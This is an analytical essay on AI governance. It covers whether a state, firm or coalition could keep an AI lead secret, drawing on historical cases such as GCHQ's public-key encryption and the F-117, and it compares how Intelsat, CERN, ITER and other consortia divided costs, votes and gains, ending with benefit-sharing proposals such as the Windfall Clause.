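A government pays for its projects out of taxes, so it doesn't need to announce progress to win over investors or customers. It may still want its rivals to know about a lead, because a weapon they haven't heard of can't deter them from starting a war, even if it might win one.

### Deterrence against surprise

In *Conceal or Reveal*, the political scientists Green and Long (2020) examine this trade-off for clandestine capabilities, which lose much of their value once an adversary knows about them. For example, a way of disabling missiles by hacking them may stop working once the enemy learns of it, because the enemy can find and repair the flaw, whereas a new tank would still work. Green and Long argue that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to reveal such a capability if they could duplicate it and the rival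 might struggle to counter it.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) describes one capability that the United States kept secret and one that it revealed. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt the Soviet command of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily if they had known about it, so the Americans kept the programme secret. But after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about it. This interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces would have found it expensive to change their procedures and encryption.

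A simple calculation captures the reasoning. Revealing a capability pays if:

*political gain > value of the secret × chance that the rival counters it × share that the state can't replace*

Suppose a secret is worth 100 units in a possible war, and revealing it would bring 30 units of deterrence. If the rival has an 80% chance of countering it once revealed, and the state could replace half of what it lost, the expected loss from revealing it is 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 units, so the state should hide it. If the rival has only a 20% chance, the expected loss falls to 10 units and the state should reveal it.

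The state can also hint at a capability by showing what it does while hiding how it works. Suppose the hint brings only 15 units of deterrence, because the rival half suspects a bluff, but cuts the rival's chance of countering the capability from 80% to 10%. The expected loss is then 5 units, leaving a net gain of 10, which is better than either hiding the capability or revealing it fully. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, thinks China does this with its new destroyers. Outsiders can see the ships but can't tell how well they would fight.

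### What a state would do with an AI lead

An AI lead consists of several secrets, and some are more worth keeping than others. A state would hide any flaws its system had found in a rival's military networks, since they are useful only until the rival repairs them.

The system's general ability is harder to counter, since a rival can't close the gap with repairs. The rival has to catch up, steal the system or sabotage the project. The state can show off its lead with little risk if the lead rests on advanced chips that the rival can't buy, but announcing a lead that rests on a clever training method is riskier, since it might point rivals towards the method. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discuss diffusion risks of this sort in an exchange about Green and Long's article.

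A state could hint at its lead by publishing results that anyone can check, as OpenAI did with its mathematical proofs. It could also privately tell a rival about one flaw in the rival's network. The state could no longer exploit that flaw once the rival fixed it, but the rival would have to wonder how many others the state knew about.

Revealing a lead can also provoke an attack, because a rival that expects to fall permanently behind may try to destroy the leading project while it still can. A state therefore has the most reason to hide its lead when the lead is large enough to frighten rivals but still too small to protect the state from them.

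### Five older technologies

| Technology | Breakthrough | Disclosure | Main reason for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency | Proof that it was possible in 1970, practical method in 1973 | 1997 | Secrecy no longer brought any benefit |
| Codebreaking at Bletchley Park | First wartime breaks of the German Enigma cipher in 1940 | 1974 | Memoirs had begun to tell the story |
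| F-117 stealth aircraft | Test aircraft in 1977, F-117 in 1981 | Stealth technology in 1980, the aircraft in 1988 | Leaks in 1980, a wish to fly by day in 1988 |
| Corona spy satellites | First photographs from orbit in 1960 | 1995 | The programme was long over and scientists wanted the pictures |
| GPS satellite navigation | First satellite in 1978 | Never hidden; promised to civilians in 1983, with full accuracy from 2000 | Air safety, then confidence that the military could block the signal locally |

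#### Public-key encryption

Public-key encryption lets people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. In the method that Clifford Cocks found at GCHQ in November 1973, the recipient multiplies two huge prime numbers and sends out the result. Anyone can use that number to scramble a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can unscramble it.

GCHQ's decision to hide its discovery fits the theory, because an announcement would have deterred nobody and any rival could have used the idea to protect its own messages. But two American academics, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the general idea in June 1976 and a working technique later that year. By October, as Bomgardner recounts in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an official at America's National Security Agency (NSA), which knew about the British work, had concluded that the secret was out. GCHQ still waited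 another 21 years to admit that it had got there first. Ellis, who had produced the 1970 proof, says in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that cryptographers normally release a secret only for historical accuracy, once further secrecy clearly has no benefit.

Secrecy may also have kept the invention from the people who could have made the most use of it. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ never understood what it had. Soldiers receive their keys through a chain of command, while civilians often need to communicate securely with strangers. Schneier goes too far in claiming that GCHQ did not see the invention as a way to manage keys, since Ellis says that his story began with the armed forces' trouble with keys. But Schneier points out that the first military device to use public-key encryption appeared only in the 1980s, long after academics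 had published the method. Ellis deliberately left applications out of his account, so GCHQ may have used the invention earlier in ways that remain secret.

#### Bletchley Park and Corona

Nearly 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park and its outstations at their peak, yet the British public did not learn about the codebreaking until 1974. Germany could have changed its ciphers if it had known, and other governments used similar machines after the war, so under the theory, hiding was again the better choice. The Soviet Union found out during the war because John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley, passed it decoded messages. A government can therefore keep a secret from its own public for decades after a rival has learned it.

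The United States disguised its Corona spy satellites as a scientific programme called Discoverer. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. He did not mention Corona's photographs, which had helped to establish this. His announcement was the kind of hint the theory recommends, because it revealed what the Americans knew but not how they knew it. As with public-key encryption, most of the secrecy came after the lead had gone. The Soviet Union had its own spy satellites from 1962, but no president publicly acknowledged the American ones until Jimmy Carter did in 1978, and the Corona pictures stayed secret until 1995.

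#### Stealth and GPS

The American government confirmed in 1980 that it had stealth technology, which makes aircraft hard to detect by radar, but hid the F-117 stealth aircraft for another eight years. Meanwhile, it apparently fed the Soviets false details. French intelligence had obtained a dossier showing what Western technology Soviet spies were looking for, so the Americans knew what kind of lie would be useful. According to a 1988 CIA assessment cited by Green and Long, the Soviets knew enough to anticipate the threat, but there was no evidence that they had a system to counter it.

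This is some evidence that hinting can work. But the account of the deception comes partly from one of its main planners, and the Soviets might have failed to counter stealth even with accurate information.

Disclosure also had a military benefit. Holmes argues that a weapon may perform badly if its users can't practise with it under realistic conditions. F-117 crews had trained mostly at night to keep the aircraft out of sight, but after 1988 they could fly by day.

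The United States could hardly have hidden GPS, since its satellites broadcast signals that anyone with a receiver can detect. Instead it made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. GPS suggests that a state will share a military technology widely if it keeps a better version or can cut others off in wartime. An owner that runs an AI model on its own computers can keep a better version for itself and can also cut off other users.

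#### What the list leaves out

We can't use these cases to estimate how long a typical secret lasts, because the list includes only secrets that have come out. A breakthrough that a government made in 1985 and still hides would be missing, so the average delay in the table is probably too short. Successes are also overrepresented, since agencies are keener to publicise them than expensive failures. Disclosure can depend heavily on luck. For example, what outsiders know about CANOPY WING comes from the intelligence service of a country that no longer exists.

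### Why AI is harder to hide

A frontier AI project needs far more electricity than a room of cryptographers does. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses about as much as 800,000 American homes. It needs power lines and cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph it during construction.

Even a very large project can be kept secret. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, but Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. The project did not have to hide from satellites, though. Today a rival could use satellite photographs to estimate how much computing power a state has, but could not tell from them how good the state's models are, or whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. A state could therefore run a secret project inside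 an ordinary commercial data centre.

The project would also need civilian researchers, and their absence could reveal it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why and wrote to Stalin. A halt in publishing would be a weaker clue now because AI companies already keep much of their research secret. But colleagues would still notice if dozens of well-known researchers left for jobs they couldn't discuss. Chip makers and cloud companies would also know about unusually large orders, and some of their staff would have little experience handling state secrets.

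A state can punish leaks more severely than a company can. In 1977 British prosecutors used the section of the Official Secrets Act meant for spies against two journalists and a former signals operator who had discussed GCHQ's work in a private flat. Prosecutors had never before used that section against people who were not spies, according to the University of Warwick's *The ABC Trial*. But a government that threatened AI researchers with prison might find it harder to hire them.

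Punishing leaks also can't stop someone else from making the same discovery. GCHQ's practical lead in public-key encryption lasted about three years, even though few academics worked on cryptography then. In 1979, the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler warned that his agency's technical advantage would erode as outsiders discovered and spread ideas that only it had known. Many more outsiders work on AI, with far more money, and leading models have typically stayed ahead for only weeks. If a state secretly held the best model and a company overtook it four months later, the state's lead would have lasted four months, even if its files stayed classified for longer.

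Secrecy would also make an AI system less useful to the state itself. The Pentagon restricts its most sensitive work to people cleared for a particular programme. According to Green and Long, even players in classified war games may have to take a secret weapon on trust, which one game designer compared to "magic pixie dust". Such secrecy is tolerable for a special radar, but much of AI's value comes from using it for many different jobs, and a state that let only 200 people use its best model would miss most of them. A state is more likely to give its forces a good model openly and reserve a better one for a few tasks, such as breaking into foreign networks.

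### Do coalitions leak more?

The Five Eyes alliance, in which the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intercepted communications, is the best-known evidence against the worry that more members mean more spies. The United States and Britain signed the founding agreement in March 1946 and extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). The United States and Britain did not publish the text until 2010, 64 years after they signed it.

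But the alliance's existence came out much earlier. In 1972 a former NSA analyst, Perry Fellwock, described it in the American magazine *Ramparts*. AP's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* reports that it was common knowledge well before GCHQ acknowledged it in 2006. Word of GCHQ's invention of public-key encryption, which it shared with the NSA, also got out early. In 1982, 15 years before the official announcement, Diffie took Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham and asked how he had come to invent it. Ellis gave nothing away, but Diffie had evidently heard something.

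Fellwock was American, and so was Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who leaked thousands of the alliance's documents in 2013. Smaller members have had breaches too, such as when Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold allied intelligence to Russia from 2007 to 2011. But the record gives little reason to think the United States would have kept its secrets by working alone.

The number of people who know a secret may matter more than the number of countries that share it. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. With 1,000 people, the chance of getting through the year without a leak is about 90%. If four allies add 50 people each, it falls only to about 89%. If the leading state instead expands its own staff to 5,000, it falls to about 61%. These figures are invented and assume that everyone is equally likely to leak. Foreign staff might be more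 likely to leak if their government disagreed with the project, but strict vetting by the coalition could offset some of this risk.

Bostrom doubts that vetting would be enough. He asks how an international project with staff from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, could prevent the theft of code or models before they were safe to deploy. CERN doesn't face this problem because it publishes its physics. Bostrom thinks security would be hardest for a project with staff from nearly 200 countries, but could be "quite daunting" even for a broad group of allies.

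A coalition can answer much of this objection by staying small, admitting only countries with strong security services, applying one clearance standard to everyone, and letting a member share in the profits without sending staff to the laboratory. Bostrom suggests that under the corporate model he prefers, the host government could insist on vetting technical staff, and a coalition's host could do the same. But a coalition of five close allies would lack much of the legitimacy a broader one could claim.

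Five Eyes agencies also have a continuing reason not to betray one another, because each receives new intelligence every day and could lose it. An AI coalition might lack this advantage, because a member that stole a finished model would have it for good. The threat of exclusion would still have some force if the next model was likely to be much better, but it would be weakest when the coalition had built a system so powerful that its successors mattered less.

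Five Eyes stayed secret partly because politicians were not told about it. Australia's prime minister reportedly did not know about the agreement until 1973, 17 years after his country joined. Such secrecy would defeat the purpose of an AI coalition whose governments are supposed to restrain one another, since a government can't object to a use of the system it doesn't know about. The members would also have to ask their parliaments for billions, which is difficult without explaining what the money is for.

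### Who could hide what

A security state has the best chance of hiding that it is ahead, because it doesn't need to sell anything, can classify the work and can prosecute people who talk about it. The lead would be easiest to hide if it came from a better method, developed by a small team using computers that rivals already knew about. Rivals would at least suspect a lead that came from a vast new data centre. At present, though, a state that got its best model from a company would also depend on that company's staff and suppliers to keep quiet.

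A firm under pressure from investors and customers could probably hide a lead for only weeks or months, but it could hide its methods for longer.

A coalition probably couldn't hide its lead for long. Ministers in several capitals would have to know how good the system was to decide how to use it, and each would have voters or allies to impress. A small coalition that vetted its staff well might still keep the model's design and most sensitive uses secret for years.

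## How Intelsat, CERN, ITER and other consortia divided costs and returns

Whether or not a coalition keeps its AI system secret, its members have to agree who pays for it and who gains from it. Governments have made similar bargains over communications satellites, particle accelerators, a fusion reactor and a space station. In each case they had to divide the costs, the votes and any revenue, and decide who could use the inventions and whose companies would win the contracts.

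### Intelsat's first bargain

The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in August 1964 to build a single global satellite system for international telephone and television traffic. The Americans had the technology to build it alone, but according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they wanted partners because a shared system that served poor countries would be a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. They also expected that AT&T would otherwise build its own network for rich countries only.

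Intelsat's founding texts, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member a quota that determined its share of the system's costs, ownership and votes. Negotiators based the quotas on each country's expected use of the system, which they estimated from its long-distance telephone traffic.

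Forethought gives the American quota as 60.1%, but the agreement's annex lists 61.0%, and the annex's 19 quotas add up to 100% only with that figure. It also fits the Americans' guaranteed majority. Countries outside the original list could take at most 17% between them, which would shrink the other quotas in proportion. The lowest the American quota could fall was therefore 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%, whereas a quota that started at 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%, short of a majority.

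Intelsat's most important decisions, such as choosing a type of satellite or approving a budget, required more than a bare majority. To pass them, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States had to win over at least one European country. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days on certain decisions needed to get the first satellites working, the requirement fell to 8.5%, which those three allies could meet. No decision could pass without the United States, but Forethought reports that members made most decisions unanimously.

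Intelsat's members expected to spend $200 million at first. The United States owed $122 million of this, Britain $16.8 million and Vatican City $100,000. Everyone who used the satellites paid a charge, which the governing committee set high enough to cover running costs, repay the investment and give investors a return. Members received the repayments and the return according to their quotas.

Intelsat awarded contracts to whoever offered the best equipment at the best price. Its managers tried to spread the work according to quotas only if two bids were about equal. Members could use inventions that came directly from Intelsat's contracts without paying, but only in equipment for Intelsat's own system. This licence was narrower than Forethought's description, which lists free access to all inventions among the benefits of membership.

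### The second bargain

The Americans got these favourable terms quickly by promising to negotiate permanent ones later. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would give the Europeans more bargaining power. The members agreed the permanent terms in Intelsat's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), which took effect in February 1973.

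From then on, Intelsat measured use instead of estimating it. Each March it set every member's investment share equal to its share of use over the previous six months, with a minimum of 0.05%. A member whose use had grown bought part of the other members' stakes, at the original cost of the assets minus depreciation. Intelsat charged everyone the same rate for the same service and aimed to pay investors a return close to world interest rates, plus an allowance for risk.

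The new agreement also capped any one member's votes at 40% and divided the excess equally among the other members of the board. The cap did not apply to investment, so a member that accounted for half of all use would still have to provide half of the capital. A major decision needed the support of at least four board members who together held two-thirds of the votes, so a member with 40% could block it unless all but three of the board agreed.

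Companies now kept ownership of what they invented under Intelsat contracts, but members could use these inventions free of charge for Intelsat's system and negotiate fair terms for other purposes. The members also dropped the rule that spread work by quota when bids were equal. Intelsat would instead choose the bid that did most to encourage worldwide competition.

### CERN and ITER

Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, CERN's governing council sets members' contributions every three years, based on each country's average national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. The council can cap what any one country pays and make allowances for poorer ones. A country that joins late also pays towards what the others have already spent.

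Each CERN member country has one vote, however much it contributes. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has one vote out of 25. Members receive no dividends, because CERN has nothing to sell. It must publish its results and may not do military work. Both rules were in its original treaty, the *Convention for the establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), published in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series. CERN put the software for the World Wide Web, which its staff had invented, in the public domain.

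CERN spreads its contracts among countries. It normally chooses the lowest bid that meets its technical requirements. But if that bid comes from a country whose companies already get their fair share of the work, CERN may let a bidder from an under-represented country match the price, provided its original bid was within 20% of the lowest. This doesn't raise the price of that contract, but it could raise prices over time if companies from well-represented countries grow tired of losing contracts after making the lowest bid.

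ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its members are the European Union (through Euratom, its nuclear energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe, as the host, pays five-elevenths of the construction cost, or about 45.5%, and the other six pay one-eleventh each. Once the reactor is running, Europe's share will fall to 34%, Japan and the United States will pay 13% each, and the other four 10% each.

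ITER's members provide roughly 90% of their construction contributions as components rather than cash. ITER credits each component at a value agreed in advance, so a member must cover any cost above that value. The ITER agreement, annexed to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006), gives members votes in proportion to their contributions. But members must agree unanimously on the total budget and on any change in how they split the cost, so a member that pays 9% can block either.

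ITER's members share scientific results equally. ITER's *Article 10 Information and Intellectual Property* requires ITER to publish its results, after allowing time for patents. Under ITER's intellectual property rules, a member that invents something during the project must let the others use the invention free of charge in publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them licences for commercial fusion, but it can charge for these.

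### Work for contributors, time for builders

The European Space Agency (ESA) promises its members work. Its "geographical return" is a ratio:

*return = a country's share of contracts ÷ its share of contributions*

If a member of the European Space Agency provides 10% of the money and its companies receive 8% of the contracts by value, its return is 0.8. The agency's founding convention set 0.8 as the lowest acceptable return, and the members later raised it. Every member contributes to basic science according to its national income, but most other programmes are optional, and countries that join them expect work for their own industries.

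The partners in the International Space Station instead divide its use. Russia keeps the use of its own modules. In the rest of the station, the United States is entitled to 76.6% of shared resources such as power and crew time, Japan to 12.8%, Europe to 8.3% and Canada to 2.3%. Europe and Japan each also keep 51% of the use of their own laboratories. The partners split common running costs in the same proportions and can pay in kind, as Europe did by flying cargo to the station. For patents, each module counts as part of the territory of the partner that registered it.

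### An illustrative division

Suppose members A, B and C have 60%, 30% and 10% of their joint income and account for 50%, 30% and 20% of usage. Ignoring running costs, their project costs $40 billion and yields $100 billion. Assume that the whole yield is the value members get from using the system, and that each member's share of it equals its share of usage.

Under the Intelsat rule, members fund the system in proportion to their use. Each member also pays charges for using the system, but gets them back as an investor because its share of ownership equals its share of use. Under the CERN rule, members pay in proportion to their income. If A is the host under the ITER rule, it pays five-elevenths, and B and C split the rest equally.

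| Billions of dollars | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from usage, under any rule | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Intelsat rule: pays | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Intelsat rule: net gain | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| CERN rule: pays | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| CERN rule: net gain | 26 | 18 | 16 |
| ITER rule: pays | 18.2 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| ITER rule: net gain | 31.8 | 19.1 | 9.1 |

Under the Intelsat rule, every member gets back two and a half times what it pays. C, the poorest member, does best under the CERN rule, where A pays $4 billion more than it would in proportion to its usage. C does worst under the ITER rule because it pays as much as B, which is three times richer.

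The voting rules also differ. CERN's rule would give each member one vote, so B and C could outvote A on ordinary matters. The ITER rule would give A about 45% of the votes and the others 27% each, if votes exactly matched contributions. Under Intelsat's second agreement, A would be entitled to 50% of the votes, but the cap would cut this to 40%, leaving B with 35% and C with 25%.

The results change if the $100 billion comes from selling the system to outsiders. An Intelsat-type project would divide the money by investment share, so the net gains in the table would stay the same. A CERN-type project would publish its results, so anyone could use them without paying. Under an ITER-type rule, the money would go to the members' companies that built the best products from the shared inventions, so each country's return would depend more on its industry than on the formula. The choice of formula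 matters most when the project has something valuable to sell, as an AI project would.

### Cost and delay

| Project | Original plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Basic global coverage by late 1967 | Global coverage in 1969 |
| CERN's Large Hadron Collider | Start in 2005, 2.6 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator | First beam in 2008, with about 480 million francs of extra cost by 2001 |
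| ITER | First operation in 2016, about €5 billion | Research to start in 2034, over €20 billion |
| International Space Station | Finished by 1994, $8 billion for the original American design | First long-term crew in 2000, about €100 billion for all partners, including running costs |
| Ariane 6, an ESA rocket | First flight in 2020 | First flight in 2024 |

Intelsat was about two years late by its own timetable, but it launched its first satellite only eight months after the members signed. It paid in cash, bought from the best bidder and had one manager, COMSAT, a private company that Congress had set up. Its task was also easier than ITER's, because COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed, whereas nobody had built a reactor like ITER.

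The formula still explains part of ITER's trouble. Europe and South Korea each made sections of the reactor's steel vessel, and Europe and Japan each made some of its largest magnets, because every government wanted its own industry to learn how. One supplier could have made all of either part. In 2022 ITER announced that the edges of some vessel sections did not match the design closely enough for welding, and had to repair them. A single supplier can make mistakes too, but it doesn't have to fit its work to that of a factory on another continent, under a different government.

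In-kind supply also makes the total cost hard to know, since each member keeps its own accounts. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated that construction would cost $65 billion, while ITER's own estimate was about $22 billion.

ESA's geographical return rule has a similar drawback. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, recommended phasing it out because it splits work among too many companies and steers contracts away from the best ones. But the rule helps explain why governments keep paying. In November 2025 ESA's members pledged a record €22.1 billion, knowing their own companies would receive much of it. CERN's matching rule is a cheaper way to spread work, but it guarantees less to each country.

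### Loyalty

Intelsat grew from 19 prospective members in 1964 to more than 140 countries by 2001. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed small. Intelsat's own members also competed with it. A member planning a separate international system had to consult the others, to avoid doing Intelsat "significant economic harm", but the others could only make recommendations. European and Arab countries built regional systems, and in 1984 President Reagan decided that private American rivals were in the national interest.

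Fibre-optic cables then took much of the telephone traffic between rich countries. Intelsat had to cut its prices on those routes, and because it had to charge all customers the same price for the same service, prices also fell in poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Rich members no longer saw much reason to support it, and with the Cold War over, the United States had less need to win over poor countries. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

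Once a private company ran Intelsat's satellite system, the member states' rights depended on their ability to enforce them. The members kept a small intergovernmental body, ITSO, to protect what they call their "Common Heritage", the radio frequencies and orbital positions that the company uses. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) says that members have lost several of these positions in the past few years. In the most recent case, the national authority responsible for a position asked to cancel the position's registration four days before an amendment strengthening the members' protection took effect.

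CERN has grown from 12 members to 25, although Spain left in 1969 and came back in 1983. The United States pulled out of ITER's design phase in 1998, returned in 2003, and in 2008 paid only a small fraction of its planned contribution for that year. No member has left ITER since its agreement took effect in 2007. The terms discourage leaving, because the host cannot withdraw, and other members could do so only after ten years and would still owe their share of construction.

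Russia and the United States have kept running the International Space Station together even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States supplies power to the Russian modules, and Russia has done most of the work of keeping the station in orbit. Neither could easily run the station alone, and this mutual dependence probably did more to hold the partnership together than the exact division of crew time.

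### What would carry over to AI

Paying by usage makes sense for satellites because two members can't use the same channel at once. An AI model costs the same to train whether one member uses it or all of them do, but members would compete for the computing power needed to run it. A coalition could therefore split the training cost by income and the running cost by usage. If training accounted for $30 billion of the $40 billion in the example, A would pay $23 billion, B $12 billion and C $5 billion.

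Usage is also a poor measure of what some members want from the project. A country might join mainly so that nobody could cut it off from advanced AI in a crisis. It would value that protection every year, but if it used little computing power, it would pay almost nothing under Intelsat's rule.

Intelsat's yearly adjustment of stakes to match usage would cause a different problem, because members could buy larger stakes for much less than they were worth. Suppose the members have written off half of the $40 billion, and C's usage rises from 20% to 30%. C could buy the extra ten percentage points for 10% of $20 billion, or $2 billion. If the system could still earn $100 billion from outsiders, that stake would be worth $10 billion. Satellites earned Intelsat's investors a modest return, so the cost of a stake was a reasonable guide to its value. With AI, a stake could be worth far more than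 it cost, and members might use the system wastefully just to qualify for a bigger one. Fixed shares, as in MacAskill's AI proposal based on Intelsat, avoid this.

Votes based on usage would be even more dangerous in an AI coalition, because a country that used more AI for weapons or research might gain a lead over its partners, and its extra votes would then help it keep that lead. In Intelsat, making more telephone calls earned a country votes but did not make it much more powerful. Intelsat's second agreement contains two partial remedies: the 40% cap on votes, and a rule that only certain kinds of use, chiefly international public services, counted towards votes, even though other kinds counted towards investment. An AI coalition could likewise give no votes for military use or AI research. It would need to monitor what members did with the system, and it might still have to ration computing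 power for those uses, since limiting votes would not limit the power members gained from the use itself.

A member's protection also depends on what it keeps if the others turn against it. A country that leaves CERN can still read the published results, and an ITER member keeps its factories and what its engineers have learned. But members that paid for an AI system in someone else's data centres could suddenly lose access and keep nothing. They would be safer if they had copies of the model, although this would make it easier to steal. They would also be safer if they supplied something the project continually needed, such as chip-making machines. Forethought points out that Intelsat's smaller members had no such leverage because the United States did not need their technology.

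That supports some in-kind supply, but not dividing up the work as ITER does. Leading AI models have usually stayed ahead for only weeks, so a project that waited two years for one country's component would no longer have a lead to share. Different countries can supply the data centres, power and chips, but a single team needs to do the training. The members could fund that team in cash and choose it on merit, as Intelsat chose its suppliers.

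The rules on inventions would work badly for an AI consortium. Intelsat could limit free use of inventions to its own satellites because satellite equipment had a fairly narrow purpose. A better training method would improve almost any AI system, including one that a member was secretly building for itself. A duty to publish like CERN's would also give the method to rivals.

Intelsat's two-stage bargain let the founders start quickly and leave the hardest arguments for later. It worked because the Americans expected their lead to shrink, so they were giving up influence they would probably have lost anyway. Forethought accepts that the United States might refuse a similar bargain if it expected its dominance in AI to grow. Even if it agreed, once its lead had grown it could ignore its promise to renegotiate. Smaller members of an AI coalition would therefore be wise to get voting caps and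 guaranteed access in the first agreement.

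## How far each owner would share its gains with outsiders

Most people would be outsiders to the leading AI project, whoever owned it. They could still gain by buying its services for less than those services were worth to them, or the owner could deliberately share benefits with them.

A company may charge a low price to share its gains or to increase its profit. According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. OpenAI later launched a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees, about $4.60. If many Indians will pay $4.60 and few will pay $20, the discount is good business. It is benefit sharing only if OpenAI charges less than it would to maximize profit.

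### Resources, access and money

In a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Dennis and colleagues describe three things an owner could share.

*Resources for development* include chips, data, training methods and skilled staff. They give a country the most independence, because it can build systems for its own languages and needs. But each resource is of little use without the others, and an owner that shares them may equip a future rival or someone who will misuse the technology.

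*Access to finished systems* spares the recipient the cost of training a model. The owner can offer access through an app, through an API that other developers build on, or by publishing the model's weights. It can shut off the app or API at any time, which helps protect against misuse but leaves the recipient dependent on the owner. Access also does little for the third of the world's population that lacks reliable internet.

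Money is the most flexible gain to share, since people can spend it on AI or on food. Sharing it doesn't directly spread dangerous abilities, but somebody has to decide whether it goes to governments or individuals, and how much each should get.

### How much value a firm normally keeps

In a 2004 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products. He estimated that innovators captured about 7% of the value at first, and that these extra profits then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up.

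A simplified formula shows how the two numbers combine, if an innovation stays useful forever:

*share kept = initial share × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + yearly rate at which profits fade)*

The discount rate measures how much less a dollar is worth if it arrives a year later. At a rate of 9%, the formula gives 7% × 9 ÷ 29, or about 2.2%. If profits faded by only 5% a year, the innovator would keep 4.5%. If it also captured half the value at first, it would keep 32%.

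A lasting AI lead could change both numbers. Profits would fade slowly because no rival could offer an equally good system. The leader could also charge each customer close to what the system was worth to them, or enter the customer's market itself. Present conditions look more like Nordhaus's. By November 2026 Anthropic was charging less than a third of April's price for a better model. As long as leads last only weeks or months, customers are likely to get most of the value even without benefit sharing, but people who can't afford the product or who lose their jobs to it may get little.

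### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profit too large to earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The share donated would rise with profits in steps, like an income tax, with thresholds set as percentages of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

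In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Company's profit in this band | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
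| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profit, or about $60 a year for each person alive today. At present the clause would cost AI developers little or nothing. Payments would start when a company's profit reached 0.1% of world output, which is about $120 trillion, so the threshold would be about $120 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $132 billion in 2025, so it would have owed 1% of the $12 billion above that threshold, or about $120 million. Anthropic would have owed nothing, since even its revenue is well below the threshold.

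O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company might sign because the promise costs little as long as success is unlikely. They assume a 1% chance that the company reaches that profit in 2060 and then pays $488 billion a year forever. Discounting to 2019 at about 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. A rate of exactly 10% gives about $1.1 billion, but a large technology company could afford even that. They also think American courts would accept the promise, because judges assess a company's decision by what it could expect at the time.

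The same reasoning explains why firms might refuse to sign now, when the expected cost of signing is probably past its lowest point. If the chance of a windfall rises from 1% to 10%, that cost rises tenfold, and it rises further if the windfall is only ten years away.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing such profits may be better overall, but they argue that the clause needs only a company's consent, not a political majority, and could pay people abroad, who rarely benefit from national taxes. They worry that firms could evade the clause through loopholes or creative accounting. Careful drafting would help, but they doubt it could stop a firm determined to break its word.

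### OpenAI's cap and what replaced it

When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with lower caps expected for later investors. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would multiply them by six within a decade. OpenAI abolished the caps when it restructured in October 2025. It gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the shares and a right to more if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*.

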